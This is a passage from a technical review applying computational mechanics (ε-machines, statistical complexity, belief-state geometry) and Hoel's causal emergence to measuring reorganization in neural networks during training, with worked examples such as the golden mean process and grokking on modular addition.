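In this theory, a process is an endless sequence of symbols, such as 0s and 1s, with fixed probabilities. Predicting it usually doesn't require storing its entire past, because many different pasts lead to the same predictions. Two pasts, x and x′, belong to the same *causal state* if every possible future, of every length, is equally likely after either one, or in symbols, if P(future | x) = P(future | x′).

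Each new symbol moves the process to a causal state that depends only on the current state and the symbol. The causal states and the probabilities of these moves make up the *ε-machine* (epsilon-machine). Its *statistical complexity* is the entropy of the causal states, C = −Σ p(s) log₂ p(s), where p(s) is the share of time the process spends in state s.

Shalizi and Crutchfield's *Computational Mechanics* (1999) uses "causal" in the weakest sense, in which one kind of event regularly follows another. It also compares C with two older quantities. The entropy rate, h, is the uncertainty about the next symbol given the whole past. The *excess entropy*, E, is the mutual information between the whole past and the whole future. E cannot exceed C, because the causal state contains all the information that the past holds about the future.

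### Three worked processes

For a fair coin, every past gives the same probabilities for future tosses, so there is one causal state and C is 0. Each toss is completely unpredictable (h = 1), and remembering earlier tosses doesn't help. Algorithmic (Kolmogorov) complexity, the length of the shortest program that prints a sequence, is instead highest for random sequences.

A strict alternation, 010101…, has two causal states, one for pasts that end in 0 and one for pasts that end in 1. The process spends half its time in each, so C is 1 bit. The last symbol determines all later symbols, so h is 0 and E is also 1 bit.

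The golden mean process is a random binary sequence that never has two 0s in a row. After a 1, the next symbol is 0 or 1 with equal chance. After a 0, it is always 1. (The name comes from the number of permitted sequences, which grows by the golden ratio with each extra symbol.) The last symbol determines the causal state. Half of the visits to the state "last symbol 1" lead to the state "last symbol 0", and every visit to the latter leads straight back, so the process spends 2/3 of its time in the former and 1/3 in the latter. The three quantities are then:

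- C = −(2/3) log₂(2/3) − (1/3) log₂(1/3) = 0.918 bits
- h = (2/3) × 1 + (1/3) × 0 = 0.667 bits per symbol
- E = C − h = 0.252 bits

The last line is a special case of C = E + Rh, which holds when the last R symbols determine the causal state and the causal state determines them. Here R is 1. An optimal predictor of this process stores 0.918 bits, although the past and the future share only 0.252 bits. The gap exists because a 1 can follow either state, and the symbols after that 1 give no information about which state came before it.

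### Optimal, minimal and unique

Shalizi and Crutchfield prove three theorems about causal states. No other way of grouping pasts predicts the future better. Among groupings that predict as well as the causal states, none has lower entropy. Any that also has the same entropy is the same grouping, apart from its labels and a set of pasts with probability zero.

The proof of minimality uses the fact that a grouping loses information if it puts together two pasts with different futures. Any other grouping that predicts as well as the causal states must therefore subdivide them, which raises the entropy. Shalizi and Crutchfield point out that minimality holds only for the hardest task, predicting futures of all lengths. Predicting only the next few symbols can sometimes take less memory.

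These theorems are the best argument for calling the measure observer-independent. Minimality rules out useless internal states, which anyone could otherwise add to a model to make its complexity as large as they liked. Uniqueness means that two people who study the same process must arrive at the same ε-machine, whatever they expected to find. In *The Origins of Computational Mechanics* (2017), Crutchfield says the original problem was how to describe a new structure objectively, and that causal states were the answer.

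However, the theorems assume that someone has already chosen the symbols and the time step, and that the exact probabilities are known. The choice of symbols can change C considerably, as in the first section's example of a counter that moves one or three squares around a ring of six. C is 2.58 bits if the observer records the exact square, because there are six equally likely causal states, but 1 bit if the observer records only whether the square is odd or even, because the process then strictly alternates.

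The low/high grouping also has only two symbols, but its ε-machine has infinitely many states, because an observer who sees only "low" or "high" has to infer the square from the record. After two seconds without a change of group, the counter must be on the last square of its group, 3 or 6, and the group is certain to change. As long as the group keeps changing every second, the probability that the counter is on the first square of its group goes through 1/2, 2/3, 3/4, 4/5 and so on, and each value gives a different forecast. The entropy of the states is 3.73 bits, so with this poor choice of symbols, optimal prediction needs more memory than it would if the observer recorded the exact squares.

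### Three definitions of emergence

Crutchfield's 1994 paper distinguishes three ideas that people call emergence. In the loosest, something new appears. In pattern formation, an observer recognizes some organization, usually with concepts chosen beforehand. In *intrinsic emergence*, the system itself uses the pattern. His example is a market in which prices come to reflect the available information, and traders, who are observers inside the system, use those prices to decide what to produce and buy. The sign of intrinsic emergence is an increase in the system's ability to process information.

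The Fourier circuit is a plausible example, because the network's later components read the sines and cosines that the earlier ones compute. But the observer's class of models still matters, because Crutchfield measures structure by the size of the best model in a chosen language. He studies a simple equation that becomes chaotic as a parameter increases. At the onset of chaos, the number of causal states grows without limit as he analyses longer sequences. A different kind of machine, which copies and joins strings of symbols, describes the same behaviour with finitely many parts. Crutchfield calls such a change of model class an innovation, and he thinks it is the key step in the emergence of complexity.

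The definition in Cosma Shalizi's 2001 doctoral thesis is easier to calculate. It uses *predictive efficiency*, E/C, the fraction of the stored memory that the past and future share. A coarse process emerges from a finer one if the coarse process has a higher predictive efficiency. The alternation has an efficiency of 1, and the golden mean process has an efficiency of 0.27. For the fair coin, the ratio is 0/0, which is undefined.

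Rosas, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *Software in the natural world*, use a different standard, which is whether a macro process is self-contained. They compare it to software. When a computer runs c = a + b, the value of c depends on a and b, and not on the electrons in the transistors. They define three forms of this independence:

- *Informational closure*: the micro details don't improve predictions of the macro process beyond what its own past allows.
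- *Causal closure*: every distinction in the micro past that affects the macro future is visible in the macro past.
- *Computational closure*: the ε-machine of the macro process is a coarse-graining of the ε-machine of the micro process.

They prove that the first two are equivalent. For a macro variable computed from the system's current state, these two also imply computational closure, but the reverse doesn't hold. The word "causal" again needs caution, because an experimenter can use causal closure to predict the effects of interventions only if the micro description leaves nothing out. Neural networks are unusually good candidates for meeting this condition, since researchers can record every weight and activation.

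The counter shows that predictive efficiency and closure can give conflicting results. A third grouping pairs opposite squares (1 and 4, 2 and 5, 3 and 6). Each second, the counter stays in its pair or moves to the next one with equal chance, whichever square of the pair it is on.

| Description of the counter | C (bits) | E (bits) | E/C | Informationally closed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact square | 2.58 | 1.58 | 0.61 | Yes, trivially |
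| Odd or even | 1 | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| Opposite pairs | 1.58 | 0.58 | 0.37 | Yes |
| Low or high | 3.73 | At most 1.58 | Below 0.43 | No |

Odd/even passes both tests and low/high fails both. The opposite pairs are perfectly self-contained but less efficient than the exact squares, so they don't emerge by Shalizi's definition.

Closure can also be trivial. Rosas and colleagues note that if one part of a system is pure noise, it counts as closed because no micro detail helps to predict it. But its ε-machine has a single state, so it computes nothing. They therefore recommend counting levels by their ε-machines, which also prevents two copies of the same process from counting as two levels. These machines form a lattice, an ordering that runs from the full micro machine to the one-state machine.

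The review *Emergence* (2025) also questions how closure relates to the idea that emergence brings something new. This matters for training because closure describes a system with fixed rules, and even an untrained network may have closed levels. To show that a level emerged during training, researchers would have to show that it is present in later checkpoints and absent from earlier ones.

### Which process in a network?

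A network in training involves at least three processes that someone could measure: the data, the weights and the activations.

The training data usually have the same statistics throughout training, so their complexity can't be used to track changes in the network. But when the process that generates the data is known, a network's performance score can be compared with the best possible score. Marzen, Riechers and Crutchfield (2023), in *Complexity-calibrated Benchmarks for Machine Learning*, generated binary sequences from large random ε-machines, for which they could calculate the lowest possible error rate. A next-generation reservoir computer, a type of network that predicts from only the last few symbols, made at least 60% more errors than that minimum. An LSTM, an older kind of recurrent network with a longer memory, made about 50% more.

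The weights do change during training, and one can treat their path as a process. Danovski, Soriano and Lacasa (2024), in *Dynamical stability and chaos in artificial neural network trajectories along training*, did this for a network with 83 parameters that learned to classify iris flowers. They used the whole training set at every step, so each set of weights determined the next. They measured how quickly runs with nearly identical starting weights drifted apart, and found hints of both regular and chaotic behaviour, depending on the learning rate. They did not calculate statistical complexity, but it is easy to work out in simple cases. It is 0 bits for weights that have settled down and 1 bit for weights that alternate between two values. One can't tell from either number what the network computes, because the weights can settle down whether the network has memorized its examples or generalizes.

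That leaves the activations, and modular addition shows what a useful signal in them might look like. After reading two numbers, an optimal predictor needs to remember only their sum modulo 97, which is the answer. This gives 97 causal states, which take log₂ 97 ≈ 6.6 bits to store if all pairs are equally likely. A lookup table that keeps all 9,409 pairs apart predicts the answer equally well but stores 13.2 bits. It is what the minimality theorem calls a rival, one that subdivides the causal states. The Fourier circuit merges pairs with the same sum modulo 97, since cos(w(a + b)) is the same for all of them.

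So the memory a network uses could fall from about 13 bits towards 6.6 as it reorganizes, while the complexity of the data remains at 6.6. This fall is hard to measure because two pairs with the same remainder will rarely produce exactly the same activations, so someone has to decide how close counts as equal. The result also depends on the choice of layer, since even a network that memorized the table would have merged the pairs by the time it produced its answer.

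### Belief states in transformer activations

One way around the problem of grouping activations is to first calculate what an optimal predictor would keep track of, then look for it in the network. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (2024), Shai, Marzen and colleagues did this with data from hidden Markov models, which produce symbols as they move between unobserved states.

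An observer who knows the machine can maintain a *belief state*, a list of probabilities for the hidden states, and update it after every symbol. For example, a machine might repeat the pattern 0, 1, random bit. At the start, the three positions in the pattern are equally likely. If the observer sees a 1, it is either the fixed 1 or a random bit that happened to be 1, and the fixed 1 is twice as likely. The next symbol is therefore a random bit with probability 2/3 and the fixed 0 with probability 1/3. If another 1 follows, that second 1 must be the random bit, so the observer knows the position. In general, the new belief is η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (ηT⁽ˣ⁾**1**). Here η is the old belief, T⁽ˣ⁾ contains the probabilities of producing symbol x while moving from one hidden state to another, and the denominator makes the new probabilities add up to one.

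The belief states that recur in the long run correspond to the causal states of the ε-machine, and the others describe an observer who is still working out which hidden state the process is in. Each belief state is also a point in a geometric space. With three hidden states, that space is a triangle whose corners represent certainty about the hidden state.

Shai and colleagues trained a transformer on a process called Mess3, which has three hidden states and three symbols, and whose belief states form a fractal inside the triangle. They then used linear regression to look for a flat projection of the residual stream, the 64 activations that each layer reads and adds to, that matched the correct belief for each input. The projection showed the fractal, even when they fitted the regression to 20% of the inputs and tested it on the other 80%. When they shuffled the beliefs among the inputs,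 the projection collapsed to the centre of the triangle, so the fractal wasn't just an artifact of the regression.

A harder test used a process in which two random bits precede a third that is 1 only if they differ. This process has 36 belief states, many of which give the same probabilities for the next symbol. The distances between beliefs in the network matched the true distances closely (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match) and matched differences in next-symbol probabilities much less well (R² = 0.31). A network that kept only what it needed to predict the next symbol would have merged the states that give the same probabilities. Shai and colleagues explain that a distinction with no effect on the next symbol may affect a later one, so the network needs to keep it. They found this geometry only by combining the activations of all layers, since no single layer contained it. Combining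 layers also gives the regression more inputs, so overfitting is a greater risk here than with Mess3.

A linear regression could miss a real structure. In the same study, Shai and colleagues cite a transformer with hand-set weights that solves the task perfectly but doesn't represent the belief states linearly, so the regression would find nothing.

#### What happens over training

For Mess3, the triangle and its fractal emerged gradually. The regression error fell throughout training, and for both processes a lower prediction loss went with a lower regression error. *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations* (2025) reports a similar pattern for processes whose most compact predictive description uses the mathematics of quantum states. The networks' match to that description improved fastest early in training, when the loss was also falling fastest. Their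 match to an ordinary model that remembers only the last three symbols remained poor throughout, which suggests the networks did not first learn a simpler approximation of that type.

This is good evidence that training builds the structure that computational mechanics predicts, but only weak evidence that the method can identify a reorganization. Neither study describes a jump, and the geometry improved together with the loss, so the loss alone would have shown much the same progress. Grokking runs, or pairs of seeds where only one generalizes, would be a more informative test.

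*Beliefs in feedback* (2026) extends the method to two interacting agents. It proves that if an observer's beliefs about the two agents start out independent, they stay independent as the observer updates them. A network can therefore store them separately without losing information, and the transformers in the experiments did develop separate linear representations. To follow these through training, the experimenters fitted a new regression at every checkpoint. This measures only whether the information is linearly available, so a new regression could score just as well even if the network had moved the information to different directions in its activations.

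Shai and colleagues showed that the belief states are present, but did not test whether the network uses them or how it updates them. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) addresses how the network updates them. It describes attention heads as performing a restricted form of the belief update that fits the transformer architecture, and uses this theory to predict the geometry of the activations.

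#### Beyond toy processes

Shai and colleagues studied processes with three to five hidden states and two or three symbols. For natural language, they expect the space of beliefs to have more dimensions than the residual stream, so a network could store only a compressed version. Nobody knows the hidden states of ordinary text, so researchers have no correct beliefs to compare the network's version with.

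*Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) avoids this problem by adding a known hidden variable to realistic text. The variable has eight states arranged in a ring, and it steers a teacher model's output as the model generates text. A student transformer with 110 million parameters then trains on that text alone. One control student trains on text without the variable, and another trains on text in which the variable jumps to any other state instead of to a neighbour on the ring. The second control can separate the effect of the variable's dynamics from the effect of having eight recognizable styles in the text.

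*Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) searches large pretrained language models for groups of features that form a triangle or its higher-dimensional equivalent. It obtains these features with sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into features that are mostly inactive. Features can also form such a shape because each covers a different range of some shared variable, without the model holding a mixture of beliefs. The method can find candidate belief geometries without a known generator, but only one cluster was supported by both its predictive ability and experiments that altered the activations.

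### Training breaks the stationarity assumption

All of these definitions assume that the process is stationary, meaning its probabilities don't change over time. Shalizi and Crutchfield list this assumption and write that they don't know how to relax it usefully. Training violates this assumption by design, because every update to the weights changes how the network responds.

Suppose a network's output alternates strictly between 0 and 1 for the first half of training and is random for the second half. Someone who pools the whole record and looks back one symbol finds a process that switches three times out of four. That process has a complexity of 1 bit but describes neither half. Muñoz, Leung and colleagues (2020) warn more generally, in *General anaesthesia reduces complexity and temporal asymmetry*, that non-stationary data produce a time-averaged model that is not minimal.

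Measuring each frozen checkpoint separately solves most of the problem, but it doesn't guarantee stationarity. A language model has more context at the hundredth token of a text than at the first, so its activations can differ systematically with position. Freezing doesn't help if the process of interest is the path of the weights during training, because that path normally doesn't return to where it started and each run produces only one.

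### Alphabet, history length and finite data

The exact probabilities are rarely available, so researchers estimate the causal states from a finite record. Muñoz and colleagues did this with recordings from the brains of fruit flies, using 18 seconds while the flies were awake and 18 seconds under anaesthesia. Complexity was lower under anaesthesia, even in the signal from a single electrode, and the difference grew when the analysis included longer histories. This is an encouraging precedent for neural networks because the measure distinguished two known states of a system without requiring an understanding of its circuits.

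Their algorithm starts with few causal states and adds one whenever a history predicts the next symbol differently from all existing states. The user has to choose how far back to look, and if the history is too short, the algorithm misses long-range structure. Marzen and colleagues show that, for their random ε-machines, a predictor that uses the last 15 symbols is still about 0.2 nats per symbol short of the optimum (a nat is 1.44 bits). That is roughly the whole difference in entropy rate between a fair coin, at 0.69 nats per symbol, and these processes, at about 0.5.

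If the history is too long, most histories occur only once or twice, and their estimated probabilities differ by chance. The algorithm then creates a new state for nearly every history, and the measured complexity is too high. As a rule of thumb, Muñoz and colleagues give a maximum history length of log₂ N / log₂ A for a record of N symbols from an alphabet of size A. A million binary symbols allow a history of 19 symbols. For a language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a million tokens allow a history of one token, and a trillion allow only two. Rounding the activations of 100 neurons to on or off gives an alphabet of 2¹⁰⁰ symbols, so no realistic record is long enough for a history of even one step.

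Researchers can reduce the alphabet by grouping tokens or neurons, but this can make a process look more complex, as with the low/high counter. Sampling too rarely can make a process look simpler. For example, an observer who checks odd/even only every other second would measure 0 bits instead of 1.

Even with perfect data, an arbitrarily small change in a process can make its statistical complexity, C, jump. This affects whether the measure can distinguish a scoring artifact from an internal reorganization. *Towards Quantifying Complexity with Quantum Mechanics* (Tan, Terno and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of a coin in a box that someone shakes every second, turning the coin over with probability q. If q is exactly 0.5, the results are random and C is 0. If q is 0.501, the last result provides a tiny amount of information about the next, so an optimal predictor has to remember it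 and C is 1 bit. The paper shows that a predictor with quantum memory would need less storage and that its complexity would change continuously, so the value also depends on whether the memory is classical or quantum.

In practice, the jump would appear once there was enough data to detect the difference, which takes roughly a million symbols for q = 0.501. A network that changed smoothly could thus produce an abrupt rise in measured complexity, just as a smoothly improving model can produce an abrupt rise in exact-match accuracy. Excess entropy provides a check because it changes continuously for this coin. At q = 0.501 it is about three millionths of a bit, so the full bit of memory has almost no predictive value.

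## Effective information and Hoel's causal emergence

Unlike statistical complexity, which describes a process as it is observed, *effective information* is defined by an intervention. The experimenter sets a system to a random state, with every state equally likely, and lets it take one step. Effective information is the number of bits that the chosen state gives about the next one. Comolatti and Hoel (2022), in *Causal Emergence Is Widespread Across Measures of Causation*, trace the measure to Giulio Tononi and Olaf Sporns, who used random perturbations to go beyond measuring statistical dependence. For example, a light switch that nobody touches has no mutual information with its bulb, because neither varies, but flipping the switch shows that it controls the bulb.

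In 2013 the neuroscientist Erik Hoel and co-authors proposed comparing a system's effective information at different scales. They call it *causal emergence* when a macro description has more effective information than the micro description. (Rosas and colleagues use the same term for a different condition, which the next section covers.) *Causal Emergence 2.0* (Hoel, 2025) explains the motivation with a thermostat that reads 20 °C. Someone who knew the position of every particle in the room could predict the reading. But the room's temperature is necessary for that reading, while the exact arrangement of particles isn't, because many other arrangements would have led to it too.

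### Determinism and degeneracy

Effective information is a mutual information, so its formula is EI = H(next) − H(next | present). In a system with n states, EI can be at most log₂ n bits. It falls short of that if the system is noisy, so that one state can lead to several others, or if states overlap in their effects, so that several lead to the same one. Two coefficients between 0 and 1 measure these losses:

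- determinism = 1 − H(next | present) / log₂ n
- degeneracy = 1 − H(next) / log₂ n

It follows that EI = (determinism − degeneracy) × log₂ n. If each state always leads to a different successor, determinism is 1, degeneracy is 0 and EI is at its maximum. If all states lead to the same successor, both coefficients are 1 and EI is 0. If every state leads to all states with equal probability, both coefficients are 0 and EI is again 0.

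### A four-state chain

Suppose a system has four states. From states 1, 2 and 3 it moves to 1, 2 or 3 with equal probability, and from state 4 it always stays there. If an experimenter sets each state a quarter of the time, the next state is equally likely to be any of the four, so H(next) is 2 bits and degeneracy is 0. State 4 leaves no uncertainty about the next state, and each of the others leaves log₂ 3 = 1.585 bits, for an average of 1.189 bits. EI is therefore 2 − 1.189 = 0.811 bits, and determinism is 0.406.

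Merging states 1 to 3 gives a macro state A, and state 4 becomes macro state B. Each macro state always leads to itself. Setting the chain to A half the time and B half the time gives 1 bit of effective information, 0.189 bits more than at the micro level, so the chain shows causal emergence. The macro description omits only the random shuffling inside A. Hoel compares this to coding for a noisy communication channel, where a good code keeps the noise from corrupting the message.

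### Where the gain comes from

In *Higher-level causation exists (but I wish it didn’t)* (2017), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson objected that the gain is an effect of normalization. If the experimenter sets each of the four micro states equally often, the system is in A three times out of four. Keeping those odds at the macro level gives (3/4) log₂(4/3) + (1/4) log₂ 4 = 0.811 bits, the same as the micro value. The whole gain comes from changing the odds of A and B from 3:1 to 1:1.

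Aaronson's example has eight states and no noise. States 1 to 7 all lead to state 1, and state 8 leads to itself. The micro description has 0.54 bits of effective information, because seven of the eight equally likely states lead to state 1. Merging states 1 to 7 raises this to 1 bit, because the two macro states are then given equal odds. If the merged state keeps its micro-level odds of 7 to 1, the macro description also has 0.54 bits. Aaronson would require the macro odds to follow from the micro odds. Under that rule, the macro state can never be more informative than the micro state, because anyone who knows the micro state can work out the macro state.

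The micro description can also reach 1 bit if the experimenter sets state 4 half the time and divides the other half among states 1 to 3. Hoel's 2017 paper, whose abstract Aaronson quotes, claims that each system has a causal capacity and that for some systems only macro descriptions use all of it. This is true of the four-state chain only because the experimenter must set every micro state with equal probability, which keeps the micro description below full capacity.

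Comolatti and Hoel confirm that average effective information shows no emergence when states are weighted by how often the system visits them on its own, and they say this was already known. They argue that this weighting is a poor basis for judging causes, because a light switch's power over its bulb would then depend on how often people use it. They also found that individual transitions can still show emergence under this weighting. *A primer on causal emergence* (Hoel, 2021) had earlier attributed the objection to a misunderstanding and compared equal weighting to the randomization in an A/B test.

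These are good reasons to intervene on a system instead of just observing it, but they don't justify intervening with different odds at the two levels, which is what Aaronson objects to. Individual transitions in the four-state chain also show no gain at the macro level when the odds are the same at both levels. Each move within A carries log₂(4/3) = 0.415 bits, and staying in state 4 carries 2 bits, in either description.

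Hoel answers more directly in the 2025 paper, arguing that if the macro odds had to follow from the micro odds, anyone testing a light switch would have to weight its positions by the atoms involved, which no scientist does. This is a fair point about scientific practice, but it means that causal emergence compares the results of two different experiments, and the person measuring decides how to run each one.

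### Is it causation, and is the macro experiment well defined?

The philosopher Joe Dewhurst, whom Comolatti and Hoel cite, doubts that effective information captures real causation. In his view, it identifies the description that best explains a system, so the emergence concerns our knowledge of the system rather than the system itself.

Comolatti and Hoel respond by testing a dozen measures of causation from philosophy, psychology, statistics and other fields. Their model has 16 states in two groups of eight and alternates between the groups, so the macro description stays deterministic however much noise and overlap they add to the micro transitions. Every measure showed causal emergence in some settings, and the gain was largest when the micro level was noisiest.

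This shows that the effect doesn't depend on one formula. But Comolatti and Hoel explain that the measures agree because nearly all of them combine the same two ingredients, so the agreement doesn't amount to a dozen independent confirmations. The result also leaves Dewhurst's question open, because Comolatti and Hoel write that a higher value can mean more causal work, more information or better explanation, depending on the measure.

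The published version of the study, *Consilience in Causation* (2025), discusses the choice of odds at more length. Equal odds can lead to absurd results if the list of possible causes is too long. If your friend forgets to water your plant and it dies, the friend's failure is a cause. But the Queen of England didn't water it either, and equal odds give the possibility of her watering it the same weight as the possibility of your friend doing so. The study prefers local interventions, which try only states close to the actual one, but doesn't specify how close. It concedes that assessing causation always involves some subjectivity, but denies that this is the source of causal emergence.

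Eberhardt and Lee's *Causal Emergence* (2022) raises three problems with the 2017 account. The first is that macro interventions are ambiguous. In the four-state chain, "set the system to A" can mean setting state 1, 2 or 3, which is harmless because all three behave alike. But suppose states 1 and 2 always led to each other and state 3 led to state 4. Averaging over the three would give a macro law under which the system leaves A with probability 1/3 at every step, but the system would actually leave at once from state 3 and never from states 1 or 2.

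The second problem is that leaving a variable out of a model and then grouping the remaining states can give a different result from grouping first and leaving the variable out afterwards. Finally, Eberhardt and Lee object that the equal odds are extraneous to the system being studied.

Comolatti and Hoel do not answer this critique directly, but they require a macro description to be *dynamically consistent*, meaning that it evolves in the same way as the micro system beneath it, or in a similar way. This requirement excludes the misleading version of A above but doesn't address the equal odds.

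### Causal Emergence 2.0

Hoel's 2025 revision starts from two simpler quantities. The *sufficiency* of a cause c for an effect e is P(e | c), the probability that e follows c. The *necessity* of c for e is 1 − P(e | not c), where "not c" means the system started in some other state. In the four-state chain, state 1 has a sufficiency of 1/3 for state 2. Its necessity is 7/9, because two of the other three states also lead to state 2 a third of the time. After the merger, A is fully sufficient and fully necessary for A.

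Determinism generalizes sufficiency, and low degeneracy generalizes necessity. The new theory scores each scale by determinism minus degeneracy, which is effective information without the factor log₂ n. The score is thus a fraction of the maximum for that scale, not a number of bits. For the four-state chain it rises from 0.406 to 1. (Hoel also allows a version that uses average sufficiency and necessity directly, and it rises from 0.333 to 1.)

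The old theory identified the single scale with the most effective information. In the new one, Hoel follows a path from micro to macro and records what each step adds, a procedure he calls *causal apportioning*. The path ends at the consistent scale with the highest score, or at the most detailed one if several tie. Hoel recommends using a path with the most steps to that scale. For the four-state chain, one such path first merges states 1 and 2 and then adds state 3 to the group. The score goes from 0.406 to 0.579 to 1, so the micro scale contributes 0.41, the first merger 0.17 and the second 0.42.

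*Emergent complexity* measures how evenly the gains are spread along the path, using the entropy of their shares and leaving out the micro scale. Here the shares are 29% and 71%, which gives 0.87 bits out of a possible 1. Hoel compares two eight-state systems that both end in two groups of four. Emergent complexity is 1.67 bits in the system where the members of each group are interchangeable. It is 2.07 bits in the system where one member of each group behaves differently, because intermediate groupings contribute more.

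The table compares the old and new measures on the two chains above and on the six-square counter from earlier sections.

| System and description | EI in bits, equal odds at each scale | EI in bits, odds carried over from the micro scale | 2.0 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-state chain, exact state | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.41 |
| Four-state chain, 1–3 merged | 1 | 0.81 | 1 |
| Aaronson's eight states, exact state | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.18 |
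| Aaronson's eight states, 1–7 merged | 1 | 0.54 | 1 |
| Counter, exact square | 1.58 | 1.58 | 0.61 |
| Counter, odd or even | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Hoel's old and new theories give different results for the counter. Grouping the squares into odd and even loses effective information, so there is no emergence in the old sense, but the new score rises from 0.61 to 1. Both values match Shalizi's older ratio, the predictive efficiency E/C from the previous section, because for this system the excess entropy E equals the effective information and the statistical complexity C equals log₂ n.

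#### Which objections it meets

Hoel presents the new theory as more robust to the choice of odds. His example has eight states in two groups of four, where each state initially leads to a random member of its own group. Because the groups are the same size, carrying the odds over from the micro scale changes nothing. Effective information is 1 bit at both scales, so there is no emergence under the old theory, but the new score rises from 1/3 at the micro scale to 1 at the macro scale.

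So the gain no longer requires a change of odds, but both scales still provide the same single bit. The score triples only because the divisor falls from log₂ 8 = 3 to log₂ 2 = 1. In the four-state chain, the smaller divisor likewise raises the score from 0.406 to 0.811 when the odds are carried over, and making the odds equal accounts for the rest of the gain. The new theory avoids Aaronson's objection by changing the claim. A high macro score means that the macro state almost fully determines the next macro state, which can be true even when it provides no more information than the micro state did.

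The new theory keeps the consistency requirement, which deals with the worst cases of Eberhardt and Lee's ambiguity. Hoel also drops the old implication that the best macro scale overrides the micro scale, since each scale now adds its own contribution. But Hoel still recommends equal odds at every scale, though detecting emergence no longer requires them. Dewhurst's question of whether the score describes the world or our explanations of it also remains open, because changing the divisor can't answer it.

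#### Every path at once

A single path can miss useful scales on other paths, so Jansma and Hoel (2025), in *Engineering Emergence*, consider every possible grouping of the states. They credit a scale only with the amount by which its score exceeds the best score among the finer scales beneath it. The scales with nonzero credit form the *emergent hierarchy*.

The four-state chain has 15 possible groupings, and four of the coarser ones get credit. The three that merge two of the states 1 to 3 get 0.17 each, and the one that merges all three gets 0.42. With the micro score, these add up to more than 1, and Jansma and Hoel acknowledge that the contributions generally don't add up to the maximum score. In their five-state example, which has one source state, a two-state cycle and two end states, only five of the 52 groupings get credit. The grouping into source, cycle and ends gets the most,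 and it is probably the one a person would choose.

They also design systems in which exactly one macro scale receives credit. These could serve as test cases with known answers for checking estimation methods. A poor choice of scale is easy to spot in these small systems. In a six-state example, the micro score is 0.63, grouping the states into suitable pairs raises it to 0.84, and another grouping lowers it to 0.13.

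### A transition matrix for a neural network

All these calculations start from a *transition matrix*, a table that lists the probability of every next state for every present state. Jansma and Hoel assume that the whole table is known. A frozen neural network meets this assumption in principle, because researchers can set its activations to any values and run it.

The obstacle is size. Three binary neurons have eight joint states, so the table has 64 entries and there are 4,140 ways to group the states. Ten binary neurons have 1,024 states and a table of about a million entries, which is manageable, but the number of groupings has more than a thousand digits. With 100 neurons, the table alone would have about 10⁶⁰ entries.

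Three shortcuts avoid the full search over groupings, but they still need the transition matrix or a good estimate of it. Jansma and Hoel use a greedy search that follows only the most promising branches. Hoel adapts a method by Zhang and colleagues that estimates the available gain from the matrix's singular values (numbers that summarize how strongly it separates different inputs), without trying any groupings. The simplest shortcut is to subtract the micro score from 1, which gives an upper limit on the gain.

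A Markov chain has the same states and the same rules at every step, but each layer of a network has its own weights and sometimes its own number of neurons. A researcher would therefore need a separate matrix for each pair of neighbouring layers, and would have to group the states of both layers.

A frozen network normally gives the same output whenever its activations are the same, so it has no noise at the micro level. Any causal emergence must therefore come from overlap, as in Aaronson's example. Comolatti and Hoel report that in systems without micro uncertainty, the micro description usually scores higher than the macro description. Rounding the activations can add noise, because two values that both count as "on" may have different effects. This noise comes from the rounding, not the network.

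Equal odds are also hard to define for activations, which are real numbers with no natural upper limit. Suppose a neuron outputs x − 1 if its input x is above 1, and 0 otherwise, and a researcher records the output in steps of 0.5. The effective information depends on the range from which the researcher draws x, even though the neuron stays the same. Drawing x evenly from between 0 and 1 gives 0 bits, because the output is always 0. Drawing from 0 to 2 gives 0.81 bits, and drawing from 0 to 4 gives 2.41 bits.

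### Effective information in layers during training

In *Examining the Causal Structures of Deep Neural Networks Using Information Theory* (2020), Marrow, Michaud and Hoel measured effective information in small feedforward networks during training. They fed random activations into each layer and estimated how much information the outputs carried about the inputs. They split this into sensitivity, or how well the connections pass on a perturbation, and degeneracy, or how much overlapping connections interfere with one another. When they plotted one against the other, each layer traced a path during training, and the layers became more distinct.

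The study showed that researchers can track a version of effective information through training without building a full transition matrix. But it didn't test causal emergence, because it measured only the level of individual neurons and did not look for a coarser description with a higher value. It also came before the discovery of grokking, which now provides better test cases. Much of the later work on causal emergence and neural networks uses the networks as tools for studying other systems. *Consilience in Causation* mentions studies that train networks to find macro states in time series, and others that look for emergent scales in simulated flocks of birds and in brain scans.

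### What the measure would record during grokking

Addition modulo 97 is small enough that we can calculate a network's effective information by treating the whole network as a single step from a pair of numbers to an answer. Giving every pair equal probability is natural here, because the inputs are a finite set of 9,409 pairs. A network that has grokked the task gives each of the 97 answers equally often and without noise, so its effective information is log₂ 97 ≈ 6.6 bits.

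An earlier checkpoint that has memorized half the table and gets most of the rest wrong also has an effective information of 6.6 bits, if its wrong answers are spread evenly over the 97 numbers. Effective information measures how reliably and distinctly inputs determine outputs, regardless of whether the outputs are correct. At this level, it would therefore miss the change between the two checkpoints.

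Grouping the pairs by their correct sum does reveal a difference. In the earlier checkpoint, pairs with the same sum often get different answers, so the grouped description has only about 2.3 bits, compared with 6.6 after grokking. But this grouping uses the answer key, so the macro value only re-expresses accuracy and would jump whenever accuracy jumped. To detect an internal reorganization, researchers would have to apply the measure to activations between the input and the answer, and find the right way to group those activations without using the answer key.

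The Fourier circuit's normal activations lie on circles. Random interventions that draw activations uniformly from a box of values would nearly all miss these circles, so the result would mostly describe how the network responds to states it never enters.

### A theorem about grokking

*Emergence via Phase Transitions* (Truong, 2026) links causal emergence to grokking with a theorem. The theory describes training as a competition between mechanisms, such as memorizing and generalizing, that each require a certain amount of energy. While the energy budget is above a critical threshold, several mechanisms fit within it and the system selects among them at random, which counts as causal noise. Below the threshold, only the mechanism that requires the least energy remains, and the noise disappears. Truong concludes that the final representation has strictly higher effective information than the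 starting level.

The conclusion relies on what Truong calls the non-degeneracy assumption, which is that the output entropy of the surviving mechanism is at least as high as the mutual information between input and output when several mechanisms competed. But the surviving mechanism has no noise, so its output entropy equals its effective information, and the mutual information before the change equals the earlier effective information. The assumption is therefore equivalent to assuming that effective information doesn't fall. It also compares the two regimes at one level of the hierarchy, whereas Truong's proof applies it to two different levels.

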